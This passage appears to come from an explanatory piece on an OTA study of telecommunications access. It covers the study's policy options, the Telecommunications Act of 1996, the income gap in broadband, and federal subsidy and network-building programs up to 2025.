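- making essential navigational tools common carriers, which must serve all customers on equal terms.

These options had different drawbacks. Subsidies would cost money and require someone to decide which services everyone needs. Letting telephone companies into cable would give cable operators a competitor, but could also add to the mergers that OTA feared would narrow access. The last option came up again in 2021, when Ohio asked a state court to declare Google's search engine a common carrier. In 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in 2025 it ordered the company to share some of its search data with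 rivals.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 addressed several of the same problems. It defined universal service as an evolving level of service that included more than a telephone line, and created discounts for schools, libraries and rural health providers. It also repealed the ban on telephone companies offering cable television. These provisions resemble OTA's options, but that doesn't show that OTA influenced the Act, since telephone companies, cable operators and consumer groups had been fighting over the same issues for years.

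The gap that followed was in newer services rather than telephone service, and it followed income much as OTA had expected. In 2023, 95 percent of adults in households earning at least $100,000 had broadband at home, compared with 57 percent of those in households earning under $30,000. The share of households with a telephone rose from about 91 percent in 1983 to about 94 percent in 2000, despite the pressure on subsidies.

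Congress has tried both subsidies and construction. A federal program that helped 23 million households pay their Internet bills ended in June 2024, when its money ran out. A 2021 law set aside $42 billion, mostly to build networks in places without adequate service. The Commerce Department rewrote the rules for spending that money in June 2025, and construction had barely begun by the end of that year.
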